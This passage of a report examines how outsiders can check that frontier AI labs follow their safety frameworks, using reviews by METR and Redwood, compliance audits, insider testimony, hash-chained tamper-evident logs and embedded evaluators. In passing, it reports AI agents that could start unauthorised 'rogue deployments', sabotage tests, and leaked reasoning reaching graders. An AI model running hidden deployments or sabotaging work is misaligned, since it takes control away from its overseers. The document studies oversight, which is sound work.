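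METR learned at least as much by asking questions, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen. Anthropic told METR privately that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had then checked by hand that the unscanned environments did not look more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

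METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR wrote that its confidence was partly based on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the review, the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so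 someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold, after contacting five who had at first given a different answer. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer. The correction hardly changes the total, but it shows how a reviewer with access to the work product can correct a claim that a reader of the report would have to accept. METR wrote a second version of its review in anticipation of a revised report from Anthropic.

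METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but did not think the report adequately supported it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

These reviews are slow. METR began the second one on 6 March and published it on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had been public for months. The reviews also depend partly on what the lab has noticed. Anthropic disclosed the larger leak of Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders on 7 April, almost four weeks after METR published its review of the model's sabotage risk. If Anthropic had not found the leak by March, even an unredacted report could not have revealed it.

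### Who can stop a review from coming out

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the research section, but it did not do so and made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a whole review.

OpenAI had similar control in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it came out. But OpenAI did give METR the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning, so METR avoided the problems with earlier checkpoints and refusals that had weakened some of the GPT-5.3-Codex tests.

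METR obtained better terms for its study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally in February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored those models, and had no right to approve the public report. Because the study covered companies rather than releases, METR could examine models that would never have a system card. It found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

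Even so, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not very relevant to the risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with them, and it receives access and tokens (credit for running models) from companies it assesses. Because METR has these reasons to hold criticism back, criticism in its reports is stronger evidence than praise.

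A lab may also not ask for a review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. For the earlier report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show some external reviewers the redacted text and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

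### Compliance reviews

METR and Redwood mostly assessed whether a lab's reasoning was sound, while a compliance review checks whether the lab followed its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) explains how an outside firm could carry out such a review. It divides the information the firm could use into four types, and the GPT-5.3-Codex release illustrates what each type could establish.

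| Type of information | Examples | What it could settle about GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published policies, organisation charts | Who was supposed to approve the release |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | Whether staff wrote a Capabilities Report and a report on misalignment |
| Operational | Staff interviews | When the Safety Advisory Group considered the model's autonomy, and what it saw |
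| Technical | Monitoring systems, code | Whether monitoring covered all internal use |

Within days, a reviewer with the committee's files could probably check most of the steps that the card did not report. The reviewer would not need to be an expert in hacking or biology.

How much the public learns from a compliance review depends on how ambitious the review is. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads only structural information, and the lab announces that a review took place. The lab could then truthfully say that outsiders had reviewed its compliance, even though the public had learned almost nothing about the release. In the "comprehensive" version, an accounting firm and specialists use all four types of information every 12 months, and the lab publishes a summary.

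Of the possible reviewers, organisations such as METR know the technology but have no experience with compliance reviews, while the big accounting firms have that experience but don't know the technology. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. They also warn that reviewers may be too lenient with a large client they want to keep, particularly if they sell it other services.

Vague commitments are harder to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers turn the framework into specific controls and check each one, much as the Hannover analysts turned rules into queries. Reviewers can also report that they lack the information to judge a commitment, which would have been a useful answer to the question of whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

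By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, but no lab appears to have published a completed one covering its whole framework. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits (Fortune, 2026). Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank working out how to make such audits effective and universal, so it mainly does preparatory work for auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. They want audits to cover a company's products, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

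Gallagher objects that an audit proves little if the standard is weak. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with the document it wrote for California's law, because Anthropic made compliance easy. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board, so companies do not set the rules for their own audits. Gallagher is right that an audit against a weak standard guarantees little about safety, but a compliance review would still establish whether a lab performed the steps it declared, which outsiders mostly cannot find out now.

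Auditors may also fall behind the technology, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). This is a serious problem when judging how dangerous a model is, but it matters much less when checking whether a report reached a committee before a release, since that check is no harder for a more capable model.

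### What insiders can report

Employees and contract testers sometimes know about a shortened or missing step long before reviewers do. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

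Both accounts may be true, because an automated test can finish overnight, while a person looking for unexpected abilities needs time. The report is good evidence that testing periods had become shorter, since OpenAI explained the reduction in its reply instead of denying it. OpenAI does not appear to have promised any minimum testing time, so the report is weak evidence that it broke a promise.

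Insiders also have reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements, the wish to keep a well-paid job, and the belief that speaking up will change nothing. Many employees would also profit if a release raised the company's value, and in one experiment that Homewood and colleagues cite, people became more willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. Anonymous reporting systems and private interviews can help. In a compliance review, staff may tell an outsider about problems they have not raised with senior managers.

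California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Because the law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the protection should cover a report that the company skipped a declared step. It probably doesn't cover an employee who goes to a newspaper, or an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents.

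A single insider seldom sees the whole process. Someone on a testing team may know that a test ended early but not that another team finished it. Testimony is therefore most useful when it includes something a reviewer can check, such as a date, a document or the name of a meeting.

### Logs that nobody can quietly change

According to Redwood, OpenAI built a system to detect automatically where it had graded models' chains of thought during training, and found cases by running it over earlier training runs. This system may be the nearest thing at an AI lab to a software team's build log. It does conformance checking with records that computers made during the work. But it covers only one rule, and outsiders see the results only if OpenAI publishes them.

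A program can also miss part of the record. Anthropic's scan failed on 4% of its training environments, so it couldn't show whether those environments were clean. If unusual environments are more likely to crash a scan, the missing 4% could be the part most worth reading, so staff were right to look at it separately.

Evaluators often see little of how a lab develops a model, as *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes. It describes technical methods that would let auditors work without the developer having to share its model with them. One simple tool for this purpose is a tamper-evident log, which uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The fingerprint of each entry in the log also depends on the one before it:

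*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ the previous fingerprint and H the function that calculates the new one. Each evening the lab would send the latest fingerprint to an outside body, which would reveal nothing about the records' contents. If somebody at the lab altered entry 40 a month later, every fingerprint from entry 40 onwards would change and no longer match those the outside body had kept.

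To be useful for checking a safety framework, each test in the log would need at least these details:

- the fingerprint of the checkpoint that staff tested
- the version of the test and its settings, including whether the model could refuse
- the pass mark, entered before the test began
- the start and end times, and the result, even if the run failed
- the version of the framework in force
- the time at which the committee received the result, and its decision

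Staff would have to record each planned test before running it, so that they could not leave out bad results.

| Entry | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 09:00 | Plan to test checkpoint A for hacking ability, with refusals removed and a limit of 20% |
| 2 | 3 March, 18:00 | Checkpoint A scores 14% |
| 3 | 5 March, 11:00 | The committee receives the result and approves the release |
| 4 | 9 March, 16:00 | Further training produces checkpoint B |
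| 5 | 12 March, 10:00 | The lab releases checkpoint B |

A system card could truthfully report that the model scored 14%, below the limit, and that the committee had approved it, even though the lab never ran the test on the checkpoint it released. A simple query would reveal this. The lab may have a good explanation, such as that further training only corrected the model's formatting, but it would have to give one.

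The fingerprints prove only that nobody changed an entry after it was written. They don't show whether the entry was accurate or whether staff ran tests they didn't log. It would help if the system that loads the models wrote the entries automatically, but an outsider would then have to inspect that system. Even with a complete log, readers could disagree about what "large-scale" means.

### Evaluators inside the lab

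A person who works at the lab every day could see many of these things directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that legislation require AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees. In September, Amodei had suggested that companies do this voluntarily. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's commitment at that time. By November, the company had begun working with such evaluators.

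Amodei's September essay gives a good reason to use embedded evaluators. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators could find the omissions. They could also see a step as it happened, which matters for rules such as OpenAI's promise to pause an activity within 30 minutes of a serious alert. A reviewer who arrives two months later cannot observe the pause, although a log might record it.

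Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. This objection is weaker against embedded evaluators than against company-written speed limits, because evaluators would make it harder for Anthropic to mislead people. It still applies to a voluntary scheme in which the company picks the evaluators and can dismiss them. A law could fix that by giving the evaluators or a public body a right of access.

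A lab that controls outside investigators' access also controls which questions they can answer. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR investigate on its premises, at first for two days. The investigators could examine activity from only one week in July, and could not run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. When the first set of data proved too limited, OpenAI invited them back twice. They learned far more than a reader of OpenAI's own account could have.

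Evaluators who share an office with a lab's staff for a year may adopt the staff's assumptions or hesitate to embarrass people they like. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk, but it would also remove people who know the company well. If evaluators can report only to the lab's management, their work will help the company correct itself, but the public won't learn from it whether the company kept its promises. At a minimum, evaluators should be free to publish a list of which declared steps they could confirm and which they could not.

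### Which check suits which step

| Check | What the outsider sees | Declared steps it could verify | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of one analysis, as by Redwood | A draft, and answers from staff | That the evidence supports the lab's conclusion about a fault | Faults the lab has not found |
| Review of a risk report, as by METR | Unredacted text and some internal evidence | That the risk assessment rests on real results, and that redactions are justified | Usually comes after release, and the lab may control publication |
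| Outside testing | The model, sometimes with its raw reasoning | That testing took place before release and on the right checkpoint | Internal approvals |
| Compliance review | Internal reports, minutes, staff and systems | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, committee approvals, yearly reviews of the framework | Vague promises, and reviewers who depend on the client |
| Insider testimony | Whatever the person's job involves | That a test took place, how long it lasted, and whether it ended early | Partial knowledge and fear of retaliation |
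| Tamper-evident log | Dated entries and their fingerprints | That tests came before release, that staff tested the released checkpoint, and that they paused an activity within 30 minutes of an alert | False entries, and work outside the log |
| Embedded evaluators | Most of what employees see | Nearly all internal steps, including safeguards before large-scale internal use | Restricted access, closeness to staff, and limits on what they can publish |
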